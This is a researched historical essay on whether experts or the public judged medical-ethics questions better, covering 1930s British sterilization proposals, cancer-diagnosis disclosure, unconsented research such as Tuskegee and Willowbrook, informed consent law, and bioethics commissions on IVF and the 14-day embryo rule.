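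The committee unanimously recommended legalizing voluntary sterilization for people who were mentally defective or had suffered from mental disorder, people who had or carried a grave hereditary disability, and anyone likely to pass on mental disorder or defect. The proposal was more cautious in some ways than the Society's first bill but covered many more people. Tredgold could sign it without contradicting himself because he had always accepted selective sterilization.

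It rejected compulsion partly out of respect for conscience, but also because it had interpreted its task as deciding whether there was an "unassailable" scientific case for compulsion, and it found none. Barad quotes a harsher sentence from the same discussion: "Defectives make inefficient parents; if only for social reasons they should not have children."

### Whether a patient could volunteer

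Under the committee's scheme, two approved doctors would examine each applicant and the family history. The Ministry of Health would have its own expert committee in case its advisers were not satisfied with the doctors' reports. Someone would also have to test whether a mentally defective applicant was fit to live outside an institution. These checks would have caught some mistaken diagnoses, but they gave less protection to a patient whom relatives or staff had talked into applying.

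In an April 1937 Commons debate, recorded in full in Hansard, Wing-Commander Archibald James, a Conservative, asked the government to give voluntary sterilization further consideration. David Logan, a Catholic Labour member from Liverpool, thought the idea incoherent. He said that anyone who understood the operation well enough to choose it was not defective. Supporters could fairly answer that the Brock Committee thought about 200,000 of the estimated 300,000 mental defectives in England and Wales could live in the community, and that many of them could probably understand that they would have no children.

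Denis Pritt, a barrister and Labour MP, accepted this answer but raised a better objection. Although many patients could make up their own minds, hospitals could offer to release them if they agreed to the operation. Pritt said it was "an abuse of language" to call such a decision voluntary in any full sense. Major Mills, a Conservative supporter, had just told the House that patients in Californian institutions often asked how soon they could have the operation so that they could leave. He meant this as proof that defective people could volunteer, but it illustrates Pritt's point. In 1930, Tredgold had also been considering sterilization as a condition of release.

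Francis Acland, a Liberal who seconded James's proposal, had argued earlier in the debate that voluntary sterilization would make compulsion less likely, because doctors needed honest family histories and relatives would stop giving them if the information could lead to forced operations. This gave a future government a reason to avoid formal compulsion, but it did not protect patients already in institutions, who might consent in order to go home.

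### The campaign stalls

The Commons first debated the report on 28 February 1934, on a motion asking the government to consider legislation at once. The debate adjourned at eleven o'clock without a vote (Hansard, 1934).

The medical profession's leaders were more favourable. The Royal College of Physicians set up a committee in 1934 that supported voluntary sterilization, and in 1935 the college's wider membership passed a resolution in favour by a significant majority (Royal College of Physicians, 2023). In another account, *Evil consequences may well follow*, the college is scathing about the committee, which was originally called just the "Committee on Sterilisation" and sometimes left the word "voluntary" out of its reports.

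On 23 May 1935 a deputation took a draft bill to the Minister of Health, Hilton Young. The deputation represented county councils, municipal corporations, mental hospitals and a joint committee that campaigned for voluntary sterilization. According to Mental Welfare, the Central Association's journal, Young agreed that opinion had advanced, but said that further progress depended on assuring the public that a law would not offend the conscience of "any substantial section of the nation". He added that Parliament had no time in any case.

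By 1937, when James raised the subject again, the Central Association actively supported legalization. The new minister, Kingsley Wood, praised James's speech and described the research under way, but doubted that the British Medical Association would back a bill. James withdrew his proposal without a vote. The physicians' college reaffirmed its position in 1938, but no government ever introduced a bill.

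### Who stopped it

The timing makes Nazi Germany a weaker explanation than most readers today would expect. The Commons rejected Church's bill eighteen months before Hitler took power. The Royal College of Physicians and several women's organizations backed voluntary sterilization even after Germany's 1933 compulsory sterilization law came into force. British supporters contrasted their proposals with that law, as the *Manchester Guardian* did when it praised the Brock Report and called the German law outrageous. Comparisons with Germany probably did the campaign some damage later. In 1937 the Labour MP Jack Jones said that the Germans had "sterilised the whole population", so that they could say nothing but "Heil Hitler".

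Doubts about the existing law are also a weaker explanation than they seem for why Parliament never passed a new one. Lawyers thought that sterilizing a "mentally defective" person was probably illegal and were unsure about eugenic operations on anyone else, so public hospitals refused to perform them, though private surgeons sometimes did so for a fee. This uncertainty kept sterilization from spreading without an Act of Parliament, but it also gave campaigners their best argument for an Act, which was that the rich already had a choice that the poor did not.

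Labour's suspicion of class bias best explains the 1931 vote, since Labour members cast more than three quarters of the votes against. It cannot explain why no law passed in the following years. At the general election that October, Labour fell to 52 seats and the National Government won more than 550. If ministers had wanted a sterilization law in 1934, Labour could not have stopped them. The party was also divided. Church was a Labour MP, and the National Conference of Labour Women supported voluntary sterilization by a large majority in 1936.

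Catholics were only about 6% of the population of England and Wales. Even with a proportional share of seats in the Commons, they could not have supplied most of the 167 votes. But they were organized, and the papal encyclical of 1930 had made their position clear. Many also lived in working-class constituencies that Labour needed. According to Mental Welfare, most Anglican and Free Church leaders seemed willing to accept a bill with safeguards for religious opinion. That left Catholics as the most obvious "substantial section" whose conscience a law might still offend, so after 1934 Young's reply gave them something close to a veto.

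That veto worked only because ministers were willing to accept it. Supporters complained that each time they returned with more endorsements, the ministry sent them away to convert more people. Sterilization would have brought a government little benefit and provoked a bitter religious argument. Even its advocates conceded that the immediate effect would be small. Tredgold's arithmetic meant they could not promise a quick reduction, which may have helped to make the bill easy to postpone. Wood also told the Commons that some American laws had failed because small groups of enthusiasts had passed them without general support. The most plausible account is that Labour MPs defeated the bill in 1931 and that ministers wary of Catholic opposition kept it from coming back.

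### Whether the public was against it

In 1930 Tredgold thought the public "unripe" for sterilization and expected Parliament to reject it unless there was a great deal of propaganda first. A few years later, campaigners claimed that the country was with them. James told the Commons in February 1934 that leading articles on the Brock Report had been "universally favourable". This was untrue, though the *Economist* and the *Manchester Guardian* had both been friendly. Six weeks before he spoke, *The Times* had published an article warning against letting medical grounds alone justify an operation, since one could make a strong case on the same grounds for killing people with dangerous infections.

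The only figure for popular support comes from the *Morning Post*, a conservative newspaper, which reported in 1935 that 78.7% of the readers it polled favoured sterilizing mental defectives. Its readers were not a fair sample of the country, and Britain had no regular national opinion polls until 1937. Historians know of the *Morning Post* poll from a letter to Blacker by a Mrs Silcock, secretary of the campaign's joint committee.

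The list of supporting organizations is more impressive. By 1935 it included the Magistrates' Association, the National Council of Women, two associations concerned with blindness and the Women's Co-operative Guild, which had a large working-class membership. Support therefore extended well beyond doctors and the rich. But committees and conference delegates passed the resolutions, and the Eugenics Society had sent lecturers to women's groups and trade union branches all over the country, so the endorsements can't be counted as dozens of independent judgments.

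The Society itself created some of the apparent public demand. In 1937 Acland quoted a letter, attributed to a man with a hereditary deformity, which said the campaigners only wanted to see "made available for the poor what is now the privilege of the rich". *Defective data* shows that Blacker drafted the letter, told the man where to send it and suggested pseudonyms. The Society then reprinted it as a leaflet. The man was real and had wanted the operation, which members of the Society's council paid for in 1931.

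Some of the demand was genuine. The Society's files contain 47 enquiries about sterilization from 1930 to 1936, nine of them from people who considered themselves disabled and did not want to pass on a condition. Others wanted reliable birth control. James said he had spoken for voluntary sterilization in a marginal seat just before a general election and received no complaints. Historians still disagree about what most people thought, but there is no good evidence that a hostile majority stopped the law, so the British case can't be counted as a victory for the public over the experts.

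Part of what the experts recommended is now ordinary medicine, since British doctors sterilize competent adults who ask for it. Their eugenic purpose has aged badly, and so has their plan to offer the operation to people who needed a doctor's permission to go home. In England, sterilizing someone who cannot consent now normally requires a judge's approval. A barrister, a Catholic politician and Jack Jones saw the problem with consent most clearly in the 1930s. Jones, who had served on a mental hospital's committee for 33 years, said that he would not trust any board, or even the doctors, to decide who should volunteer. Some leading psychiatrists, including Blacker, remained attached to eugenics even after 1945, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Eugenics in psychiatry part two* (2022).

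## Doctors who withheld diagnoses and experimented without consent

Critics of Britain's sterilization plans doubted that a patient in an institution could freely consent to an operation. Many American medical researchers of the next generation did not ask for consent at all. In ordinary practice, most American doctors also hid cancer diagnoses from their patients. Researchers surveyed doctors, patients and the general public about withholding diagnoses within a few years of one another, so the doctors' views can be compared directly with everyone else's.

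### What patients with cancer wanted to know

Doctors had long considered it kind to conceal things from patients. *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), the report of a presidential commission on medical ethics, quotes a Hippocratic text that advises physicians to hide most things from the patient, including his future condition. *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies* quotes a doctor who in 1927 urged every physician to "cultivate lying as a fine art".

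In 1961 Donald Oken, a psychiatrist at Michael Reese Hospital in Chicago, published a survey of 219 doctors there. About 90% said they generally did not tell patients they had cancer. According to Tomori, Angelos and Bennett, in *Communication*, even the doctors who did tell patients often avoided the words "cancer" and "malignancy". The table compares Oken's result with other surveys, most of which appear in *Communication* or in Aljubran (2010), *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients*.

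| Year | People surveyed | Position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 100 patients with cancer | would prefer to know | 89% |
| 1950 | 100 people without known cancer | would prefer to know | 82% |
| 1953 | Philadelphia doctors | always tell the patient | 31% |
| 1957 | Wisconsin tumor patients and relatives | doctors should tell | 87% |
| 1961 | 219 Chicago doctors | generally tell the patient | about 10% |
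| 1962 | American adults | doctors should tell | 60% |
| 1977 | 264 university-hospital doctors | prefer to tell | 97% |
| 1982 | American adults | would want to know | 96% |

The early patient surveys were small and local. Time reported that 85 of the 100 cancer patients in the 1950 survey said they already knew their diagnosis. Doctors had probably told the patients they thought could bear it. The respondents without cancer were only imagining the news. Still, other surveys gave similar answers. Otis Bowen, a general practitioner in a small Indiana town, asked 477 of his own patients, all of them white, and Time reported that 96.5% would want to know.

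The public was less sure when the question was about somebody else. Pollsters asked American adults in 1948, 1955 and 1962 whether a person with cancer should be told, and only 60% to 64% clearly said yes. Many people apparently wanted the truth for themselves but would have kept it from a relative. Aljubran describes the same pattern in Saudi Arabia, where 113 of 114 patients in one survey wanted all the information about their cancer. In another survey, only 51% of people visiting hospitals would have told an incurable patient rather than the family. American doctors may therefore have been listening to families more than to patients. Even so, the public in 1962 was about six times as likely as Oken's doctors to favour telling the patient.

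### Why doctors changed their minds

In 1977, Novack, Plumer and colleagues gave Oken's questionnaire to 699 doctors at a university hospital (*Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, 1979). Of the 264 who replied, 97% preferred to tell patients they had cancer. These doctors worked at a different hospital from Oken's, and those who favoured openness may have been more willing to reply. Even if every doctor who didn't reply had preferred not to tell, about 37% of the 699 would still have favoured telling, nearly four times Oken's figure.

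Doctors who withheld diagnoses and those who later disclosed them both said that clinical experience had taught them their policy. Experience can hardly have justified both policies, and a doctor who almost never told patients had little chance to learn how they took the news. Oken concluded from other answers in his survey that the doctors who withheld diagnoses had really decided on emotional grounds. Novack and colleagues likewise attributed the later policy of telling the truth to "emotion-laden personal conviction". Doctors could have tested the belief that patients who were told would give up and die sooner. One Philadelphia doctor in the 1953 survey supported it with a story about a single patient.

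Better treatment is part of the explanation. By the 1970s surgery, radiation and drugs were saving more people, and it is hard to put someone through months of chemotherapy without saying what it is for. Doctors also stayed evasive when treatment could do little. In the presidential commission's survey, 85% of the public wanted a realistic estimate of how long they had to live if they had a cancer that usually kills within a year. Only 13% of doctors said they would be most likely to give a patient with advanced lung cancer a straight statistical prognosis. UChicago Medicine's *Few physicians share prognosis with dying cancer patients* reports that in a later study, doctors would have given dying cancer patients their best guess in 37% of cases and a deliberately inaccurate one in 40%, even if the patient asked.

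But better treatment can't fully explain why doctors began telling patients they had cancer. In the 1980s, oncologists in Japan, Italy and Spain estimated that fewer than 40% of their colleagues used the word "cancer" with patients, while those in Sweden and Denmark put the figure above 80%, though all these countries had much the same drugs. Aljubran also attributes the change to the American rights movements of the 1950s and 1960s and the revelations about Nazi experiments. Nor does the lack of good treatment excuse the old policy, since most patients in 1950 wanted to know even though their prospects were worse. Patients who can't be cured may still want to make a will or say goodbye to their children.

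At least one ethicist had sided with the patients early. Joseph Fletcher, an Episcopal priest who taught Christian ethics, argued in *Morals and Medicine* (1954) that patients have a right to the truth about their condition. But the patients didn't need moral training to get this question right, because they knew what they wanted and the doctors were partly guessing at it.

The view that has stood up best is that patients should be told their diagnosis if they want to know it, and the public reached that view before doctors did. In a 1982 survey, 97% of the public said patients have a right to whatever information they want, although 44% thought the doctor was the best judge of how much to disclose. This right doesn't require doctors to tell everybody. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995) found that support for telling a patient about metastatic cancer ranged from 47%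 among Korean Americans to 88% among African Americans. It recommended that doctors ask patients whether they want the information or would rather leave matters to their families.

### The Nuremberg Code

After the Second World War, American judges in Nuremberg tried 23 Germans, most of them doctors, for crimes that included freezing and infecting concentration-camp prisoners in experiments. Their 1947 judgment listed ten conditions for research on people, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first condition says the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential" and requires that the subject know enough about the experiment's nature, duration, purpose and risks to make an informed decision. Another condition allows the subject to end the experiment.

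At the Nuremberg doctors' trial, the defence pointed out that American scientists had infected prisoners in Illinois with malaria. Andrew Ivy, a physiologist who advised the prosecution, testified that American researchers followed ethical rules of their own. The American Medical Association had adopted those rules only the previous December, at his suggestion.

Most American researchers thought the Code did not apply to them. Jay Katz, a psychiatrist who taught law at Yale, later said they had considered it a code for barbarians, which ordinary physicians did not need. The Code also had no force in American law. A more serious objection was that its first condition, taken literally, forbade research on small children and on anyone too confused to consent, even research that might help them. That was a good reason to amend the Code, but it did not excuse researchers from asking competent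 adults for their consent.

When the Army began putting rules based on the Code into its research contracts, Harvard Medical School objected that rigid rules could do more harm than good. Henry Beecher, an anesthesiologist, was one of the professors who made this case in 1961. Five years later he published the best-known attack on American medical research.

### Beecher's 22 examples

Beecher's *Ethics and Clinical Research*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1966, described 22 studies by respected but unnamed researchers. The studies had put people at risk, usually with no sign that the subjects had agreed. In one, doctors gave placebos to 109 servicemen with streptococcal infections, although they knew that penicillin prevents rheumatic fever, and two of the men developed the disease. In another, researchers injected live cancer cells into 22 elderly patients at a Brooklyn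 hospital and told them only that they would receive "some cells".

Beecher had started with 50 examples, and only two of the original reports mentioned consent. He had looked for bad cases, so these figures don't show how common such research was. His review of 100 consecutive human studies from a leading journal in 1964 is a better indication, and he judged 12 of them unethical. If he was right, most published research was acceptable, but editors and readers would still have come across unethical work regularly.

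Doctors were divided over the Brooklyn case. Three young physicians at the hospital refused to give the injections. The state's licensing authority found Chester Southam, the cancer researcher in charge, guilty of unprofessional conduct and put him on probation. A few years later the American Association for Cancer Research elected him president.

Beecher's paper is evidence for the experts' moral judgment as well as against it, because he was a medical researcher himself and needed inside knowledge to find the studies and see what was wrong with them. But his views were closer to his colleagues' than his reputation suggests. He still thought a conscientious investigator protected patients better than a consent form did. He also wrote that ordinary patients will not knowingly risk their health for the sake of science, and that every experienced investigator knows this. An investigator who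 didn't ask for consent could therefore guess that the patients would have refused.

The public, by contrast, had almost no chance to judge the studies, which had appeared in journals that few laypeople read. Even the subjects often did not know they were taking part. The public's silence before 1966 is therefore not evidence that it approved or that it would have judged better.

### Willowbrook

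One of the 22 examples came from the Willowbrook State School, a crowded New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities. From 1956, Saul Krugman of New York University gave hepatitis virus to newly admitted children there to study the disease and how to prevent it.

Krugman had a real defence. Hepatitis was so common at Willowbrook that most children caught it soon after arriving, and it was usually mild at that age. His subjects lived in a cleaner unit that shielded them from the school's other infections. Their parents had signed consent forms, and official bodies had approved the work. The research helped distinguish two kinds of hepatitis and develop a vaccine against one of them.

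This defence is weak because it depends on accepting the school's condition as given. The state could have reduced the crowding and filth that spread the virus, and the children's helplessness was a reason to do so. Beecher complained that the published report did not indicate what the parents had learned about the dangers. When the school stopped ordinary admissions in 1964 because it was full, some families could get a place only through the research unit. Those parents faced the kind of pressure Denis Pritt had warned about in the debate on voluntary sterilization.

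Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian at Princeton, condemned the study in *The Patient as Person* (1970), arguing that it is wrong for parents to volunteer a child for research that isn't meant to treat that child. Physicians were split. In 1971 the *Lancet* published a letter attacking the study and agreed with the letter, but leading American medical editors defended Krugman. In 1983 he won a Lasker Award, one of the highest honours in American medicine.

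### The Tuskegee syphilis study

In 1932 the United States Public Health Service began following Black men with untreated syphilis in Macon County, Alabama, where a treatment programme had just run out of money. Government doctors planned to examine about 400 men with the disease and about 200 without it, compare their health over time, and perform autopsies when they died. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study*, the study was originally meant to last six to eight months, but it went on for forty years.

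The doctors told the men they had "bad blood", a local term for several ailments, but never told them they were subjects in a study of untreated syphilis. They described painful diagnostic spinal taps as special free treatment. The men also received meals, rides to the clinic and some medicines, but not enough to cure syphilis. Families got help with burial costs if they agreed to an autopsy. The Tuskegee Institute, a Black college, lent its hospital, and a Black nurse, Eunice Rivers, kept in touch with the men for decades.

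Officials argued that the men were too poor to get treatment anyway, and that the drugs of the 1930s, chiefly arsenic compounds, were slow and toxic. Yet the Public Health Service recommended those same drugs to everyone else. It also got local doctors to agree not to treat the men. According to The Clinical Times, researchers arranged with the county draft board during the Second World War to keep the Army from treating them. By the early 1950s penicillin was widely available, so officials could no longer argue that treatment was too toxic. They continued the study, partly because it could not be repeated now that a cure existed.

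None of this was secret from the medical profession. Brandt's *Racism and Research* (1978) describes a first report in 1936 and further papers every four to six years through the 1960s. The first report, whose title included the words "Untreated Syphilis in the Male Negro", found that only 16% of the men with syphilis showed no sign of illness, compared with 61% of the men without it. In 1965 Irwin Schatz, a young heart specialist in Detroit, wrote to one of the researchers that he was astounded that doctors would let patients with a curable disease go untreated. The researcher noted that it was the first such letter the team had received, and did not answer it.

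### Buxtun, the 1969 panel and the newspapers

Peter Buxtun had no medical degree. He interviewed patients with venereal disease for the Public Health Service in San Francisco and heard about the study from colleagues. In 1966 he complained to his superiors that it was unethical. They summoned him to a meeting in Atlanta, where a senior official lectured him on the study's value. In 1968 he wrote again, pointing out that all the subjects were Black.

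This time officials convened a panel of mostly physicians, which met in February 1969. No member was Black, and none specialized in ethics. The panel discussed whether penicillin could still help elderly men and whether a reaction to it might harm them. Gene Stollerman, head of medicine at the University of Tennessee, argued that the men deserved treatment, but the others preferred to continue the study until the last man had died. They also wanted the support of the county's medical society, whose members, by then mostly Black doctors, agreed to cooperate.

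Buxtun eventually gave his documents to the Associated Press, which published Jean Heller's story on 25 July 1972. The *New York Times* ran it on the front page the next day, and newspapers, politicians and civil rights leaders reacted with outrage. At that time, 74 of the men were still alive. Brandt reports that at least 28, and perhaps more than 100, had died directly of advanced syphilis.

Within a month the government had appointed a new panel under Broadus Butler, the president of historically Black Dillard University, according to SNAC's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel*. Its nine members included physicians, lawyers and a union leader, and five of them were Black. The study ended that November on the panel's advice, but officials did not authorize treatment for the survivors until the following March. In its *Report on Charge I* (1973), the panel judged the study unethical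 from the start. In 1974 the government settled a lawsuit for $10 million, and Congress required research review boards and set up the commission that wrote the Belmont Report, a statement of principles for research. President Clinton formally apologized in 1997, according to the CDC, the federal public health agency that had taken over the study.

Tuskegee allows an unusually close comparison between experts and the public. The panel of 1969 and the newspaper readers of 1972 knew the same central fact, that the government was leaving sick men untreated to see what happened to them. Nearly all the panel accepted this, while the public reaction was overwhelmingly hostile. The outcry is an imperfect measure of public opinion, because critics are more likely than supporters to write to newspapers. It also reflects only American opinion after the civil rights movement, and white Alabamians in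 1936 might well have read the same story with indifference.

### Professional interest and distance from the subjects

Researchers had an interest in continuing, because their careers depended on publications and stopping the Tuskegee study would have meant admitting that they should have stopped years earlier. Social distance from their subjects also made it easier to continue. The subjects in the studies Beecher described were often soldiers, charity patients or people in institutions, who were unlikely to be the researchers' friends or to complain. John Heller, who ran the Public Health Service's venereal disease division in the 1940s, later called the Tuskegee men "subjects, not patients; clinical material, not sick people".

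Those who objected tended to work directly with patients rather than with data. Buxtun interviewed people with syphilis, and the Brooklyn doctors who refused to inject cancer cells were responsible for the patients' care. But contact with patients did not always lead people to object. Nurse Rivers knew the Tuskegee men better than anyone and stayed with the study until it ended. Doctors also hid cancer from patients they saw every week, which distance cannot explain. Closeness may have made these doctors more likely to hide the diagnosis, because it made the conversation more painful for them and they could mistake their own discomfort for concern about the patient.

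### How the courts established informed consent

The legal right to informed consent came mainly from patients who sued after treatment went wrong. English and American law had long treated surgery without consent as a form of assault. In 1914 Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, wrote that every sane adult has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". The plaintiff, Mary Schloendorff, said surgeons had removed a tumor after she agreed only to an examination. She lost because the court would not hold a charitable hospital liable for its doctors' acts. The decision did not settle how much a doctor had to tell a patient before she agreed.

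The phrase "informed consent" entered American case law in 1957. Martin Salgo had woken up with his legs paralysed after doctors injected dye to X-ray his aorta, and a California court held that doctors must disclose the facts a patient needs to consent intelligently. Katz later discovered that the court had copied this passage from a brief by the American College of Surgeons. But the surgeons also argued in the brief that doctors should have discretion over how they discussed risks.

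In a 1960 case about radiation burns after breast surgery, the Kansas Supreme Court ruled that doctors had to tell patients what a reasonable doctor would disclose. Under that test, the profession decided the moral question of what to tell patients. For example, a Chicago doctor who hid a cancer diagnosis in 1961 could have shown that nine in ten of his colleagues did the same.

Courts in Washington, D.C., California and Rhode Island broke with this approach in 1972. In the Washington case, a surgeon had not warned nineteen-year-old Jerry Canterbury that his back operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. The court held that doctors must disclose whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Laypeople on juries could now judge whether doctors had said enough, without evidence of medical custom.

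*Making Health Care Decisions* notes that none of the court decisions that created the doctrine of informed consent cited the Nuremberg Code. The judges were an academic elite of a sort, but their authority came from the law, and most patients would already have accepted the principle they borrowed. Medical societies opposed the doctrine in state legislatures. By 1982, according to the commission, 26 states judged disclosure by professional standards and only nine by what a patient would want to know. When the commission surveyed doctors on what informed consent meant, only 9% mentioned the patient making a choice or stating a preference.

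## The record of national bioethics commissions

A national bioethics commission is a group that a government appoints to study moral questions in medicine and science and recommend rules. Congress created the first one in the United States after the Tuskegee scandal, and other countries soon had their own. A minister or president usually chooses the members, most of whom are doctors, scientists, lawyers or clergy rather than ethicists.

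Commissioners don't represent the population the way a poll sample does, but they hear witnesses, argue with one another for months or years, and publish their reasons. People answering a poll may have formed their opinions in seconds. Unlike philosophers in a seminar, who also argue at length but can leave a question open, commissioners have to recommend something and then depend on other people to act on it.

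Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, quotes the chairman of an American commission of the early 1980s, who wrote with a colleague that such a body "has only the power of persuasion" and so needs to be nearly unanimous. The need for agreement can distort a commission's advice. Most of that commission's staff wanted to say that people have a right to health care, but most of the commissioners did not, so the commission settled on the vaguer claim that society has an obligation to provide access. The philosopher Baruch Brody complained that the commission should have set out the rival theories of justice and let the public choose, which is close to what Mintz-Woo later proposed.

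### The National Commission and the Belmont Report

The post-Tuskegee commission had eleven members and worked from 1974 to 1978. Congress allowed no more than five to be researchers who had experimented on people. The others were three lawyers, the civil rights leader Dorothy Height, and two ethics teachers, Albert Jonsen and Karen Lebacqz. The health secretary had to act on the commission's recommendations or publish his reasons for refusing.

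The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Belmont Report* (1979) rests on three principles. Respect for persons means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing likely benefits and minimizing risks. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so that researchers don't choose poor patients or inmates just because they are easy to recruit. The commissioners concluded from these principles that researchers must obtain informed consent, weigh risks against benefits and select subjects fairly.

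The Belmont Report acknowledges that its principles will not settle every case. For example, respect for persons seems to require letting prisoners volunteer for experiments. But prison life can push people into volunteering, so the same principle also seems to require keeping researchers away from prisoners.

Stephen Toulmin, a British philosopher who advised the commission, noticed that its members usually agreed on what to recommend, even in detail, but not on why. Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and humanists to humanist ones. Toulmin wrote, in a passage Benjamin quotes, that "they could not agree why they agreed about it". He and Jonsen later argued in *The Abuse of Casuistry* that moral knowledge consists mainly in recognizing clear cases, such as obvious cruelty, and comparing harder cases with them. A reviewer asked why anyone would then need ethical theory to solve practical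 problems.

If Toulmin and Jonsen were right that the commissioners' agreement did not come from theory, the commission's success is weak evidence that ethicists judge moral questions more reliably, since ethicists differ from others mainly in their knowledge of theory. Height or one of the lawyers may have judged the cases as well as Lebacqz did. Tom Beauchamp, the commission's staff philosopher, continued to defend principles, but he described them as relatively general norms of conduct, which leaves much room for judgment in applying them.

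Agreement is stronger evidence for a conclusion when people reach it from different premises. But the commissioners had met every month for nearly four years and heard the same witnesses, so they were not independent in the sense Condorcet's theorem requires. They also did not always agree. David Louisell, a law professor, dissented in 1975 when the others were willing to permit some research on fetuses that women were about to abort. The commissioners agreed more easily on questions like Tuskegee, where public outrage had already settled the main point.

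### Bioethicists and the public on in vitro fertilization

In vitro fertilization (IVF) means fertilizing an egg in a laboratory and placing the embryo in a woman's womb. By the late 1960s, the Cambridge physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe were trying to make it work. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund them, partly on ethical grounds.

Paul Ramsey, the Princeton theologian who condemned the Willowbrook study, thought IVF was wrong for a similar reason. In a 1972 article in a leading medical journal, he argued that it might damage the resulting child, who could not consent to the risk. Doctors could not rule out such damage without trying the procedure, so he concluded they must never try it. Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist who was turning to ethics, had made much the same argument in 1971. Kass also feared that IVF would lead to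 experiments on embryos, women carrying babies for other people, and parents choosing embryos for their traits, among other things, and he thought people would come to see children as products.

Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born healthy in July 1978. In a Gallup poll soon afterwards, 60% of Americans approved of the procedure and 28% opposed it. More than half said they would use it themselves if they could not have a child otherwise, presumably because they saw childlessness as the harm to avoid.

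IVF is now routine. HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing by Britain's fertility regulator, reports just over 6,000 IVF patients in Britain in 1991 and more than 52,000 in 2023. About 1 in 32 British babies now comes from IVF. The great majority of these children are healthy, but they are more likely than others to be born early or underweight, and slightly more likely to have birth defects, partly because of twin pregnancies and their parents' infertility.

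Ramsey's fear of damaged children was reasonable in 1971, when nobody knew what IVF would do. But his rule against imposing risks on children without their consent was unreasonable, because it would also forbid ordinary conception. Kass's predictions were more accurate, since embryo research, surrogacy and embryo selection all followed. People still argue about whether these practices are bad. Ruth Deech, who once chaired the fertility regulator and strongly supports IVF, warned the Lords that surrogacy was exploiting poor women (Hansard 2026).

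The public looks better than Ramsey and Kass in this comparison, but the comparison is not quite fair, because they wrote before Louise Brown's birth and Gallup's respondents answered after it. According to a widely repeated account, most Americans in a 1969 Harris poll thought IVF was against God's will. Kass also partly changed his mind, and by 1979 he accepted IVF for married couples using their own eggs and sperm. Other ethicists had never objected, including Joseph Fletcher, who had defended patients' right to the truth and who welcomed IVF from the start.

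The birth of a healthy baby apparently persuaded both Kass and much of the public. That evidence existed because the Browns, a working-class couple from Bristol, were willing to try IVF, and nobody would have had it if doctors had followed Ramsey's rule.

In 1979 the US health department's Ethics Advisory Board concluded that the government could ethically fund IVF research if scientists kept embryos for no more than 14 days. The government let the board lapse the following year and funded no such research.

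### The Warnock Committee and the 14-day rule

The British government appointed a committee in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, a theologian and social workers. In 1984 they recommended that Britain license IVF and allow research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilization.

Some people thought an embryo had the same right to life as an adult, while others thought it mattered much less. Parliament had to pass one law for everybody. Warnock wrote that the committee felt bound to permit research, partly because of its benefits for infertility, miscarriage and inherited disease. But most members thought a human embryo deserved some legal protection, so they wanted to limit the research.

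The 14-day limit had a biological basis. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* explains that the primitive streak, the first trace of the body's layout, appears around then, after which the embryo can no longer split into twins. The possibility of twinning doesn't quite show that no individual exists before that point, as some people infer, because a flatworm that could become two worms is still one worm. Warnock also had a practical reason for a fixed number. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14".

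Seven members dissented on embryo research: three opposed it altogether, and four accepted it only on embryos left over from fertility treatment. The committee therefore approved creating embryos for research by nine to seven. Later legislators have been no more united. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 in November 2026 to let scientists create embryos for research, while keeping a 14-day limit.

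Benjamin describes the British rule as a compromise in which members supported a policy that did not match their own moral views. Warnock was looking for a law that people who disagreed could live under, which is different from working out the moral status of an embryo. If the law worked, that was evidence of the committee's political skill, and perhaps of its wisdom, but not evidence that it was right about embryos.

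In 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists and patients then campaigned for the research, and in 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow it. The resulting Act included the 14-day limit but required research to stop earlier if the primitive streak appeared before then.

### Proposals to extend the limit

For decades the 14-day limit barely restricted scientists, because they could not keep embryos alive in the laboratory for that long. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept some alive for about 13 days, and pressure to change the rule grew. The International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its own strict 14-day limit in 2021. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, announced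 in 2024 that it supported an extension.

Supporters argue that many pregnancies fail and some defects begin in the third and fourth weeks, a period scientists can rarely observe in any other way. A bioethicist writing for the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that promotes research on infertility and genetic disease, argues that science has changed enough since 1990 to justify a 28-day rule. According to its chief executive, the HFEA also considered objections from people who reject all embryo research and from others who want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before asking for longer. It decided that the case for extension was stronger.

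Warnock's appeal to benefits supports extending the 14-day limit if the later research would be valuable enough. But people who opposed embryo research in 1984 and accepted the limit as a settlement have reason to feel cheated if Parliament moves it as soon as it starts to hold back research. After one extension, they may also doubt that a 28-day limit would last.

Some members of the public have deliberated on the 14-day rule for human embryo research. Most of the 70 people in one public dialogue supported some extension or change, provided that regulation stayed strict, according to the press release *Public support for extending the 14-day rule on human embryo research* (2023). The sample was small, and one of the organizers, the HDBI, is a group of researchers who study human development. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day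 rule'* (2026) describes a larger exercise, in which more than 100 people from across Britain met to learn about the rule and discuss it. The council said it was not advocating any outcome, and in December 2026 it was still inviting the public to compare three possible approaches.

Like commissions, such panels give people time to learn and argue, but their members are closer to a cross-section of the population. Simana (2023), in *Malleable Morality*, gives a reason to use them even where experts are available. She suspects that experts' moral judgments are often intuitions that they absorb from the people around them and justify afterwards, and that meeting people with different intuitions would improve the experts' reasoning. She concedes that nobody has tested the whole psychological model behind this argument, and that the evidence on experts comes from outside ethics.

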